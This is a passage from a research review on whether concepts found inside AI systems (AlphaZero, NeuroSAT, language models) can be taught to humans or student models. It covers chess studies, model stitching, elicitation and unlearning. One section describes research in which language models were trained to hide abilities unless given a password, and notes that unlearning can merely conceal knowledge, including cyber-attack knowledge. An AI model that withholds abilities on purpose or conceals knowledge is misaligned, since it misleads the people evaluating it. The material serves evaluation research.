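The authors acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. They reply that players at this level look for hidden ideas all the time and are probably harder to prime than weaker players. That is reasonable, but the players had just seen AlphaZero's answers to at least a dozen puzzles, most of which they had got wrong, and one player described an idea as "not natural". Distrusting the natural move would probably have earned them a few points in the final phase whatever the concept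 was.

The study could have included a control without recruiting more grandmasters. Each player could have attempted the early and late puzzles for one additional concept without seeing its solutions in between. If scores on that concept had risen as much as on the others, the lessons would have taught something general. At ten minutes a puzzle, this would have taken each player about 80 minutes.

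A separate control group would be much harder to arrange because there are too few world champions. If general practice raised players' scores to 32% and the right lessons raised them to 47%, a study would need roughly 160 test puzzles in each group to detect the difference four times out of five. At twelve puzzles per player, that means fourteen grandmasters in each group.

Another problem is that an answer counts as correct only if it matches AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero is designed for optimal play, whereas people play to beat opponents who get tired and run short of time. A grandmaster who passes over a queen sacrifice with no immediate benefit may be making a good decision for a real game.

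According to the preprint, a correct move didn't count if the player's reasoning was wrong. This guards against lucky guesses, but it meant someone had to judge the reasoning. The main text of the *PNAS* article doesn't mention whether the markers knew which phase an answer came from.

The authors also note other factors that could have raised or lowered the scores. Puzzles vary in difficulty, and a player who expects a brilliant move may overthink a position and miss a simple one, which would lower the final score. Players might also have understood the concepts more deeply with more time.

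They also warn that teaching a network may differ from teaching people. The student network went through its lessons many times, while a grandmaster got a few minutes with each of four solved puzzles. A concept could easily be teachable to one and not the other. The procedure for choosing concepts depends on success with a network predicting success with a person, but the study gives no evidence that it does, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the machine filter. The authors could have tested this by including a few concepts that the filter rejected.

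### Fitting the lesson to the learner

During the second phase, a grandmaster could see the moves AlphaZero chose but could not find out what was wrong with any other move. Schut and colleagues suggest adding an interactive part where the player tries out moves and AlphaZero responds. Kim and colleagues go much further and propose that a language model teach through conversation.

Their argument starts from Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of tasks a person can do with help but not alone. Easier tasks teach nothing new, and harder ones are too hard even with help. The zone differs from person to person, so a fixed set of lessons will suit some pupils better than others. The four grandmasters, for example, all received the same kind of lesson, although one had solved none of the early puzzles and another had solved six of sixteen.

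Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which the model keeps track of what the user understands and offers help without waiting for the right question. This gives the user a better understanding of how the model works. To keep track, the model can simply remember that the user has never heard of gravitational waves, or it can store an explicit map of what they have understood so far.

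For chess, they imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce a new word for a concept, such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles at the edge of the player's ability, and answer questions. Their paper argues for a research programme and reports neither a working tutor nor an experiment with users. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 that taught people concepts drawn from a language model found none, though one may well exist.

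There is some evidence on a smaller question, whether language models take account of what a learner lacks. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave models a task that they had earlier used with human teachers. A learner walks down a network of points, collecting the reward at each one, but knows only some of the connections between them. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path, and may reveal one connection. A good teacher works out from the path what the learner probably knows, and picks the connection $x$ with the highest expected benefit:

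$$U(x) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \zeta)\,\big(V_{T \cup \{x\}} - V_{T}\big)$$

Here $T$ is a set of connections that the learner might know, $\zeta$ is the path it took, and $V$ is the best total reward it can reach with a given set. In an invented example, one connection would add 10 points, but there is only a 20% chance that the learner knows the rest of the route, so the expected benefit of teaching it is 2 points. Another would add 6 points, and there is a 90% chance that the learner knows the rest of that route, so its expected benefit is 5.4 points. A teacher who considered only the size of the reward would choose the first connection, even though the second has the higher expected benefit.

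Most of the language models chose much like the ideal teacher in the formula. Some human teachers reasoned about the learner, and others relied on rules of thumb such as the size of the reward. Harootonian and colleagues then asked people, before teaching, to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. People taught better with this extra step, and continued to do so after it was removed. The language models also marked sensible connections, but their teaching didn't reliably improve, and some taught worse. A better prompt may therefore not be enough to improve a tutor.

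The learners in this task were also programs that always made the best use of what they knew and lacked only a few connections. It is much harder to tell what a chess player has failed to see in a position. The teacher could also read all it had to teach from the network in its prompt, whereas Kim and colleagues want a model to teach ideas from its own internals. They concede that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who speak fluently but struggle to teach the grammar. They hope the human's questions will help both sides work out the reasons for the model's behavior.

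### Judging an interactive teacher

Kim and colleagues would test understanding by prediction. Let $f(x, y)$ be a function that gives the correct label for an input $x$ and an output $y$, for instance whether a position shows concept 23, or whether the model would rate a reply as good. After the conversation, the learner guesses the label $\hat{c}_i$ for each of $n$ new cases, and the score is the share of correct guesses:

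$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{c}_i = f(x_i, y_i)\big]$$

Testing whether people recognise a concept requires a model or procedure that can supply the true labels. Without one, the fallback is a practical result, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating goes up. The two measures can disagree. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, so they might have done well at recognising the concept and badly at using it.

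It is harder to repeat a study, or to tell which part of a lesson worked, than to get a score. Kim and colleagues describe the person as "entangled" in the method, because the learner's replies determine what the model teaches next. Two people who start with the same prompt may receive quite different lessons, and a small change of wording can change what the model teaches. A conversation also leaves no single explanation for other researchers to check, although they suggest that the model could write a summary at the end.

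These difficulties don't rule out a controlled test. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk with the same tutor for the same length of time, about either the concept being tested or a different one. Although every conversation would be different, comparing the two groups would still show whether the tutor's lessons on the concept helped. The test would need a lot of people, and they would have to be experts if the concept were advanced.

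Kim and colleagues propose using language models as simulated learners to save money during development. A developer could try hundreds of versions of a tutor overnight and drop the ones that fail. They expect this to provide a useful signal but only partly substitute for tests with people. A simulated pupil has probably been trained on much of the same text as the tutor, so it may have already learned the concept or be able to use a hint that would confuse a person. It also doesn't get bored or stick to lifelong chess habits unless someone tells it to act that way. Experiments with written explanations have already found differences between human and machine students. For the final judgement, Kim and colleagues still want evidence from practical tasks, such as whether people who have talked with the model can find its faults more quickly.

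## Passing on internal representations instead of examples

The chess student learned from example positions, and may have picked up something other than the intended concept. One way to avoid this is to give the student the teacher's internal numbers directly. Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) did so in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, using a network that solves logic problems. They adopted the chess paper's definition of a concept and listed teachability as one of its requirements.

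### The teacher and the concept of support

The problems are instances of Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Each has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is false". The parts of a clause are called literals, and a clause holds if at least one of its literals is true. The task is to find values that make every clause hold. A problem with 1,500 variables and 6,000 clauses can be very hard, because changing a variable to fix one clause may break several others.

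The teacher is NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. It keeps an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, for every literal and every clause. In each round, the clauses update their embeddings from the literals they contain, and the literals then update theirs from the clauses they appear in. The training problems had 10 to 40 variables and came in pairs, one solvable and one not, that differed in a single literal, so crude statistics could not distinguish them. The only feedback was whether each problem had a solution. NeuroSAT classified 85% of new problems correctly. It also learned to find solutions without being shown any. For 70% of the solvable problems, sorting the literal embeddings into two clusters, true and false, gave a solution.

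The main concept that Shoham and colleagues looked for is support. Take the clause

$$x \lor \bar{y} \lor \bar{z}$$

which reads "x or not y or not z", and suppose all three variables are true. The first literal is then true and the other two are false, so the clause depends entirely on x, and x is said to support it. If y were false instead, the clause would have two true literals and no variable would support it.

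A variable's support is the number of clauses that would break if its value changed, so a variable with support 5 is probably best left unchanged. SAT algorithms used this idea before NeuroSAT existed, so unlike the chess concepts, it was not meant to be new to humans.

To find it in the network, Shoham and colleagues ran NeuroSAT on problems with 500 to 2,000 variables and computed the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which they varied most. The first component explained about 90% of the variation and the second about 8%. A literal's sign on the first component gave its truth value, and its distance from zero roughly gave its support. On hard random problems that NeuroSAT solved, 81% of the cases with support 0 fell in the expected range. In two groups of failed runs, the figures were 60% and 46%. This suggests that the network relies on support, although a failed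 run may garble everything else too.

### A student that copies embeddings

Shoham and colleagues made the student by simplifying NeuroSAT. They first replaced its memory units with simpler ones, and could still train the model on NeuroSAT's original objective, predicting whether a problem has a solution. They then removed the clauses' memory of their own previous state and simplified how each literal uses its negation. The final model had 91% fewer weights and biases than NeuroSAT, and they could not train it on the original objective.

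Training it to copy NeuroSAT's embeddings worked. Ideally, the authors would have matched the two principal components, but they rejected this because principal component analysis is not differentiable, and training needs a loss that is. Instead they gave each network a linear encoder that compresses an embedding from 128 numbers to 64, and trained the student to make its compressed embeddings match the teacher's. For the literals in round $t$, the loss can be written as

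$$\text{loss}_t = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{\ell} \big\| E_S\, h_S^{(t)}(\ell) - E_T\, h_T^{(t)}(\ell) \big\|^2$$

where $n$ is the number of variables, $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the student's and teacher's embeddings of literal $\ell$, and $E_S$ and $E_T$ are the encoders. A second pair of encoders does the same for clauses, and training alternates between the two over 50 rounds. (With this loss alone, both encoders could output zeros and match perfectly. Each encoder has a decoder that expands the 64 numbers back to 128, and a penalty for poor reconstruction presumably prevented this, but the paper doesn't describe one.)

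When the authors compared all 128 numbers, training did not converge, and they concluded that the compression was necessary. This fits the idea that a concept is minimal, since the student apparently learned only after some of the embedding was removed. But their wording suggests that they compared the 128 numbers directly, which would have removed the encoders as well as the compression. The encoders let the student arrange its numbers differently from the teacher's, which a direct comparison doesn't allow. Training with an encoder from 128 numbers to 128 would show which change mattered.

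### How good the student was

The main text reports that the student's accuracy is identical to NeuroSAT's. The appendix shows something different for random problems, which get harder as the number of clauses per variable approaches about 4.26:

| Clauses per variable | Solved by NeuroSAT | Solved by the student |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 67% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% |
| 4.2 | 58% | 23% |
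| 4.25 | 43% | 16% |

Over the last four rows, NeuroSAT averages 54% and the student 29%. The two are nearly equal only on very sparse random problems and on "planted" problems, which the researchers generated around a solution chosen in advance. The student solved at least 96% of the planted problems at every density. The claim of equal accuracy is wrong, though it is still impressive that such a small network solves any of the hard problems.

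The student represented support about as well as its teacher. On the hard random problems, the first component correctly marked 89% of the supported clauses in both networks. Yet the student solved about half as many of the hardest problems as the teacher. Perhaps support isn't enough to solve them, or perhaps 89% is an easy score to get. The student adds up the embeddings of each clause's literals. If true literals counted as 1 and false ones as −1, a clause with one true literal would add up to −1, one with two to 1, and one with three to 3. A student that had copied only the truth values could then pick out the supported clauses with almost no extra computation.

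### What the student was taught

The experiment shows that the student could learn something from NeuroSAT's embeddings that it could not learn from the original objective. It is much less clear that the student learned support, because the 64 numbers left after compression probably also encode the truth values and how often each variable appears. The experiment did not include a student trained on the truth values alone, or on embeddings with support removed, so it provides little evidence about any single concept.

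The two kinds of training also give the student very different amounts of information. A problem with 40 variables has 80 literals and almost 200 clauses. With 64 numbers for each literal and clause in each of 50 rounds, the student gets nearly 900,000 target numbers, whereas the original objective supplies a single yes or no. That much feedback could make a network trainable even if no part of the feedback corresponded to a concept.

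Another experiment in the same paper isolates support better. WalkSAT, an older algorithm, starts from random values, picks a clause that fails and changes one of its variables. Shoham and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing the variable. They had seen how often NeuroSAT changed variables with different levels of support, so they made the algorithm pick one with support 0 two-thirds of the time and one with support 1 otherwise. The new version converged about 1.5 times faster. An existing variant that always prefers support 0 came second, so some of the improvement was available without NeuroSAT. The learners were the researchers, who already knew what support was and learned from the network how to use it.

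### Stitching language models together

Researchers have also passed internal representations between language models, usually without training the model that receives them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, paired a smaller and a larger model from the same family, such as the versions of Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They ran the same text through both and fitted an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's:

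$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$$

A second map, $T_\downarrow$, goes the other way, and training penalizes the two maps when they fail to undo each other. Neither model's weights change. The method is called stitching because one can run the first layers of one model, apply the map, and run the remaining layers of the other.

Stitching GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gave a next-token loss of 3.08, where lower is better. The small model alone scores 3.07 and the medium one 2.77, so the combination was about as good as the small model alone. The Gemma pair did worse, with a loss of 3.28 from small to large, compared with 2.52 for the small model alone.

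The maps can also carry a whole sparse autoencoder from the small model to the large one. The large model's activations go down through $T_\downarrow$, through the small model's autoencoder, and back up through $T_\uparrow$. Because the maps are affine, this is the same as a new autoencoder for the large model, in which each unit's direction $d_i$ becomes $d_i P_\uparrow$. The new autoencoder was much worse than the original. The share of variation it failed to explain rose from 21% to 42% for Gemma and from 11% to 39% for GPT-2. But it was a good starting point for further training, and in a pair of small Pythia models it cut the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variation by 30 to 50%, assuming the small model's autoencoder already exists.

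Units that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently in GPT-2. Units that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. This matters for teachability tests because most concepts people want to test are about meaning.

Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors for languages. Each vector was the difference between average activations on text in that language and on English text, and they used it to steer replies to 163 prompts that didn't ask for the language. These are some of the results for the larger Gemma model:

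| Language | Replies in that language, using the model's own vector | Using the smaller model's vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |

Without steering, at most about 1% of replies were in any of these languages.

### Recognising a concept without learning it

In the French result, the larger model must already have been able to answer in French, and the smaller model's vector only made it do so. A single vector can't contain French vocabulary and grammar. So the vector didn't teach the larger model French, even though it worked far better than that model's own vector. When the researchers remove the vector, the larger model is exactly as it was before.

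The same is true of a probe. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on a smaller model and applied them to a larger one through the map, often with good accuracy. The map and a linear probe together are a linear calculation on the larger model's activations, so they can only read information that is already there. A successful transfer is therefore evidence that the two models represent something in similar ways, but it doesn't show that one acquired it from the other. The same reasoning applies to *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues), which uses a linear transformation to relate steering vectors across language models.

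Even the evidence of similarity needs care, because a map always produces a vector, whether or not the second model has the concept. Suppose the first model has a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and the second has one only for San Francisco. The two directions are active on many of the same passages, so a map fitted to ordinary text would probably turn the bridge direction into a vector close to the one for San Francisco. Steering with that vector would produce replies about San Francisco, which a careless researcher would count as a success.

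The map may also learn part of the task itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes how, in image models, ordinary stitching can exploit useful cues that the original models had never seen. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much of this unwanted learning occurs. If the untrained network does nearly as well as the first model, most of the performance comes from the map.

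A failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show that the receiving model lacks the concept. The larger Gemma model replied in Greek 87% of the time with its own vector and 4% of the time with the transferred one, so it could clearly produce Greek, and the map had lost the direction. Transfer generally worked better for languages that were more common in the kind of web text used to fit the map.

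### Narrowing the lesson to one concept

To test a single concept by copying, the student needs a much narrower target than a whole embedding. The obstacle that Shoham and colleagues describe seems avoidable. Once someone has computed the teacher's principal component, it is a fixed direction, and a dot product with a fixed direction is easy to differentiate. In a text model, with $v$ as the teacher's concept vector and $z_T(x)$ and $z_S(x)$ as the two models' activations on a text $x$, the loss could be

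$$\text{loss} = \sum_x \big( w \cdot z_S(x) + a - v \cdot z_T(x) \big)^2$$

Training adjusts the student's weights along with $w$ and $a$, which turn the student's activations into a predicted score. A control student would train on the same texts but learn to predict scores from a different direction, chosen so that its scores vary about as much. The concept-specific gain would be how much better the first student does than the control on new cases.

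If the student already has the concept, training will fit $w$ to it and the student's weights will hardly need to change. The student could also learn to compute the score without using it for anything, so the final test has to be based on what the student writes.

Parts of this design already exist for image models. *Concept Distillation* (2023) maps a teacher's activations into the student's space, finds the vector for a chosen concept there, and uses it in the student's training loss. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) includes an undistilled student for comparison and measures how well linear probes can recover 20 concept scores from each student on held-out data, but probes alone can't show that a student uses a concept. The nearest equivalent for language models is *Circuit Distillation* (2025), which trains a small student to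 match selected internal components of a larger teacher as well as its outputs. Its students did better than those trained on outputs alone, but the components carry out a whole task and may involve several concepts.

To test teaching, stitching would need a student that changes. In its current form, it could help with the first phase of a teachability test, which is to check whether the student already has the concept. Researchers should also train a probe directly on the student, since the Greek example shows that a map can miss a concept the student has.

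To teach with a stitch, the researchers could have the teacher score each lesson text for the concept. They would then add the mapped vector to the student's activations in proportion to the score, while training the student's later layers on a task that needs the concept. A control student would get the same vector with the scores shuffled among the texts, so that they carried no information about which texts express the concept. If the first student did better on new texts, it would have learned to use the concept, though the teacher would still be recognising it. To test whether the student could also recognise the concept, the researchers would have to remove the teacher's scores. A student trained with the scores throughout might depend on them, so the researchers would probably have to phase them out during the lessons.

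## What chess provides that text does not

All of these designs for text need a student that lacks the concept. In chess, an early AlphaZero checkpoint filled that role. Schut and colleagues also had a single move to score, a search tree with better and worse lines, and lessons without words, so the student could not succeed by learning vocabulary alone. Researchers who work with text have to replace each of these with something less clear-cut.

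### Elicitation and learning

A pretrained language model's training text covers most concepts that people have words for. If the model's score rises after the lessons, it may have learned the concept, or the lessons may have led it to use knowledge it already had, which researchers call elicitation.

Lessons may elicit an ability the model already has, even when its starting score is low. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show certain abilities only when given a password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning was the best way to bring out these abilities without the password, examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and steering was ineffective. This is a problem for teachability tests because fine-tuning is also the most thorough way to teach.

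Elicitation can take very little training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to 50% of a performance gap. A hundred parameters can store little new knowledge, so most of that improvement presumably came from abilities the models already had.

Some improvements do look like learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a version of it trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It measures coverage, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of many attempts. The paper concludes that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave the trained version new reasoning patterns, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers,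 stayed within the limits of the original model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

Coverage could also serve as a stricter test of whether the student already knows a concept. Before the lessons, researchers could ask the student for 200 answers to each test question instead of one. If even a few of them show the concept, the student already had access to it. The questions have to be open-ended, because a student guessing among four options will eventually pick the right one by chance.

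Another approach looks at how the student improves. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a student absorbs from its lessons. For each lesson $i$, they take the student's loss on the answer just before training on it, $\ell_i$, and subtract the average loss on new cases after all the training, $L_{\text{test}}$:

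$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

The loss is 1 bit when the student gives the right answer a probability of one half, and 3 bits when the probability is one eighth. In an invented case of elicitation, the first lesson cuts the loss from 3 bits to 1 and further lessons change nothing. The average reduction is then 2 bits per lesson after one lesson and 0.5 after four. A student that has to learn the concept from scratch might also start at 3 bits but still be at 2.8 after two lessons, an average reduction of 0.1 bits per lesson, and make most of its progress later. So the average falls steadily in elicitation but may rise at first in real learning.

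Donoway and colleagues report that both patterns appeared in arithmetic and reasoning tasks on several families of models, although the full results are in a companion paper. When they taught a model a skill in a different notation beforehand, the pattern changed from learning to elicitation, and the task needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. Their measure was near zero when they shuffled the answers among the questions. A teachability test using this approach would train students on several numbers of prototypes and compare the results. The measure depends on the training procedure, so the procedure has to stay the same throughout. The measure also does not show whether the student understands the concept or has found some other pattern that predicts the answers.

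### Choosing an ignorant student or making one

Some open language models, such as Pythia, come with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining, so researchers could follow the chess rule and take the latest one that still does badly on the concept. But a language model learns about bridges, grammar and irony from the same stream of text, and a checkpoint early enough to lack a common concept probably can't write a coherent paragraph either. The rule is more promising for rare or difficult concepts, which a model might learn only after it can write.

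A small, fully trained model is easier to get and writes better. But it was usually trained on much the same kind of text as its teacher, so it will have learned the common concepts too. If it fails to learn a difficult concept, its size may be the reason.

Researchers can also try to remove the concept from a capable model, which they call unlearning. Song, Guo and Lin (2026) did this in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* to create a beginner in Python for human students to teach. They collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions in 22 categories, such as functions and lists, partly from websites and partly from ChatGPT. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of the 16 largest categories, which contained 1,823 questions. They used 903 of these questions for unlearning, 730 for testing, and the rest, along with the six smaller categories,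 to preserve the model's other knowledge.

Song and colleagues made Mistral-7B-Instruct unlearn by training it with LoRA towards plausible wrong answers. The model got about 85% of the questions right before unlearning, around 75% after unlearning on a tenth of the questions in the target categories, and less than 50% after unlearning on four tenths or more. They then retrained the unlearned models in two ways. One used the forgotten questions with their correct answers. In the other, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, coached the student by explaining its mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned the student on those conversations. Both methods recovered only part of the lost accuracy, though coaching recovered more.

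One of Song and colleagues' examples concerns a Python command that raises a new error "from" an earlier one. Before coaching, the student chose the answer that this hides the earlier error for security. Afterwards it chose the correct answer, that the command links the two errors, and explained it correctly. Song and colleagues call this genuine conceptual change, but the student may have remembered the answer, since it was retrying a question it had just discussed with the coach and its new explanation closely follows the wording of the correct option. They also claim in the abstract that unlearned students behave more like novices than models told to act like novices do, but in the limitations section they leave that comparison to future work.

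A bigger doubt is whether the student ever lost its knowledge of Python. Training on wrong answers could teach a model to give wrong answers without removing what it knows. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They made a model unlearn facts that were unrelated to one another, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so any improvement on the remaining fifth must come from knowledge that was still in the model.

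They expressed the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are for the untaught facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, provided the unlearning did little damage to other abilities. One of those methods was training on incorrect answers, which is close to what Song and colleagues did.

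Other work supports this. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut a model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 0, and retraining brought it back to 78.2. Prompting never recovered the material, so a researcher who tested this student model only by prompting would have wrongly concluded that it lacked the knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, also finds that they tend to hide knowledge, and describes models that recovered it after a little fine-tuning on related but harmless data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes some progress with a method that also changes the minor directions in a model's activations, which retraining mostly leaves unchanged. After retraining, models treated this way had much lower accuracy on a test of cyber-attack knowledge, but the test covers only one kind of knowledge.

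The design by Deeb and Roger suggests a better control for unlearned students. Researchers could make the student unlearn two unrelated concepts, test it on one, and give the control student lessons on the other. Suppose an unlearned student scores 45% on the tested concept, 70% after lessons on the other concept and 76% after lessons on the tested one. Of the 31-point gain, 25 points came from undoing the unlearning and only 6 were specific to the concept. Song and colleagues had no such control. Their test questions were new to the student but came from the categories it was relearning, so it is impossible to tell how much of the recovery was learning.

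The safest way to ensure that a model doesn't know something is to invent it. Deeb and Roger generated random names and birth years, and a model trained on some of them got at most 31.2% of the others right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. (When they taught a model these birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%, so recently added knowledge may be easier to remove.) Researchers could likewise invent a rule for classifying texts, train it into a teacher and see whether the test detects it in a student. This would show whether the test works, but not whether the concepts that a teacher picked up by itself can be taught.

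### Scoring an answer in words

In chess, a student passes if its top-ranked move matches AlphaZero's. The closest equivalent for text is to check whether the student's most probable next token matches the teacher's. This requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) points out that models from different families often divide text differently and that many commercial models don't expose their probabilities. The comparison therefore works best within one family of open models.

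Most tokens in a passage also have nothing to do with the concept. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that after students were trained on longer solutions or those of a larger model, the tokens that moved most in their rankings were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, five of which depend on the concept, and the student matches one of those five and 60 of the other 95, for a score of 61. If it learns only the teacher's style, it might match 70 of the 95, raising its score to 71. If it learns only the concept, it matches all five concept tokens and scores 65. Control lessons from the same teacher would also teach the style, so subtracting the control's score removes most of the style's effect, but the remaining difference is small and hard to distinguish from noise.

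Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens, because students learn the format of an answer quickly, which obscures how they learn the rest. For a reply without a separate answer, researchers could run the teacher twice, once normally and once with the concept vector's direction removed from its activations, and then score the student only at positions where the removal changes the teacher's most likely token. This method would not work for a vector that has no effect on the teacher's output.

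Classification is simpler. The student reads a passage and says whether it shows the concept, or picks one of several options as in the Python study. The score is easy to compute and doesn't require matching tokens. But recognising a concept is easier than using it, and guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions. A concept without a human name also has no independent labels, so the researchers have to take them from the teacher, for instance by counting a passage as positive if its score on the concept vector is above a threshold. The student is then learning to predict the vector, which might not represent anything worth knowing.

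Free text can show whether a student uses a concept, but it has to be graded, usually by another language model. In Song and colleagues' coached sessions, a judge graded both the chosen option and the explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rewrote the student's replies to improve their grammar and tone, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the judge saw the original or the rewritten versions. A rewritten answer could easily get a better grade than the student deserved.

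A judge needs to know the concept being taught. This is no problem for flattery. If only the teacher has the concept, either the teacher must grade its own student or another judge must rely on a description in ordinary words. A judge may also give higher grades to replies that are better in an unrelated way, such as being longer or more fluent. Researchers can reduce this risk by not telling the judge which lessons the student had, and by testing the judge on replies whose grades they already know, including good replies that lack the concept.

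### Better and worse continuations

A language model has no equivalent of AlphaZero's search tree, because it normally writes one token after another and leaves no record of worse continuations. Researchers can create an equivalent by having the teacher continue the same opening text many times and ranking the results.

In maths or programming, a program can rank continuations by checking their answers. Researchers already select correct solutions in distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Kajitsuka and colleagues, for example, kept only the solutions in which the larger model reached the right answer. The wrong solutions that such studies discard could serve as the worse continuations.

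Outside chess, the ranking has to come from preference data, where people or models have marked one of two replies as better. Hewitt and colleagues' position paper used such data to define new words for a human notion of diverse replies and a model's own notion of a good reply.

The chess method can't use these pairs as they stand, because it compares two lines move by move. After three moves, both lines have reached a position where the same side is to play. The tenth token of one reply and the tenth of another may have no such connection, since one could be in the middle of a name and the other at the end of a sentence. A workable alternative is to average the activations over each continuation and require that

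$$v \cdot \bar{z}^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot \bar{z}^{-} + m$$

for each pair, where $\bar{z}^{+}$ and $\bar{z}^{-}$ are the averages for the better and worse continuations and $m$ is a minimum gap, which excludes a vector of zeros. Averaging loses the order of events, so this would find plans less well than the chess method does.

The pairs of replies may also differ in too many ways. If the better replies are usually longer, the easiest vector to find is one for length. Pairs of equal length would prevent that, but the better reply might still be more polite or more detailed. If people chose the better replies, the vectors will also tend to reflect what people already value. To find concepts that people lack, the teacher should rank the replies. In chess, the result of the game shows whether the teacher's preferences are good, but with text this is hard to tell unless the subject has checkable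 answers.

### Passages that show the concept and little else

The chess study took the top 2.5% of positions as prototypes for its simplest concepts. The same percentage of text passages would be far too many for a unit in a sparse autoencoder. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million units were ever active, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. An average unit is active on at most about one token in 40,000, or one 100-token passage in 400. At least nine tenths of the passages in the top 2.5% would not activate the unit at all.

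Taking only the highest scores has a different problem. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes how the sentences that most activate a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, can suggest one simple concept when the neuron does something much more complicated. A connection between neuron 221 and song titles seemed plausible until the researchers tried 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, where the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. A later survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports that neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. This is partly because each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible sentences, so its highest-scoring ones can share something that has little to do with the neuron in general.

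A teachability test might not reveal this. If the lessons and the test both come from a collection where the top passages are all about songs, a student can pass by learning to look for songs, even if it has never seen the test passages. The BERT paper advises researchers to use several datasets. For a teachability test, they could take the lessons from one, such as news articles, and the test from another, such as fiction.

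Near-miss negatives also help. Like the hard negatives in AxBench, they resemble a prototype but lack the concept. Given a prototype $x^+$, one way to find them is to search a large collection for the most similar passage with a low concept score:

$$x^- = \arg\max_x \; \text{sim}(x, x^+) \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z(x) < \tau$$

$\text{sim}$ is a measure of shared words or topic, $z(x)$ is the teacher's activations on the passage, and $\tau$ is the cut-off. For a passage about fog on the Golden Gate Bridge, the search might return one about fog on San Francisco's cable cars. Researchers could also have a language model edit the prototype as little as possible until its score drops. Near misses in the lessons show the student what to ignore, and those in the test reveal whether it relies on the city or the weather.

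Researchers should also sample passages across activation levels, not just from the top. For example, they could sort the passages that activate a unit into five bands by score and draw equally from each. A student taught only with the top passages for the Golden Gate Bridge unit would probably learn about one bridge, but the unit also responds more weakly to other sights, which suggests that it might represent something closer to famous landmarks. If the student has learned the concept as the teacher represents it, the student's own scores should rise from band to band. The weakest bands may be mostly noise, so it would be sensible to use them for testing but not for teaching.

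### When the student can't follow the teacher

Even with good lessons, a student may be too weak to learn from its teacher. Li and colleagues trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared long solutions, full of second thoughts and checks, with short ones, and those of a teacher with 72 billion parameters with those of one with 3 billion. These are the average scores on five maths tests for some of the students, all from the Qwen2.5 family:

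| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
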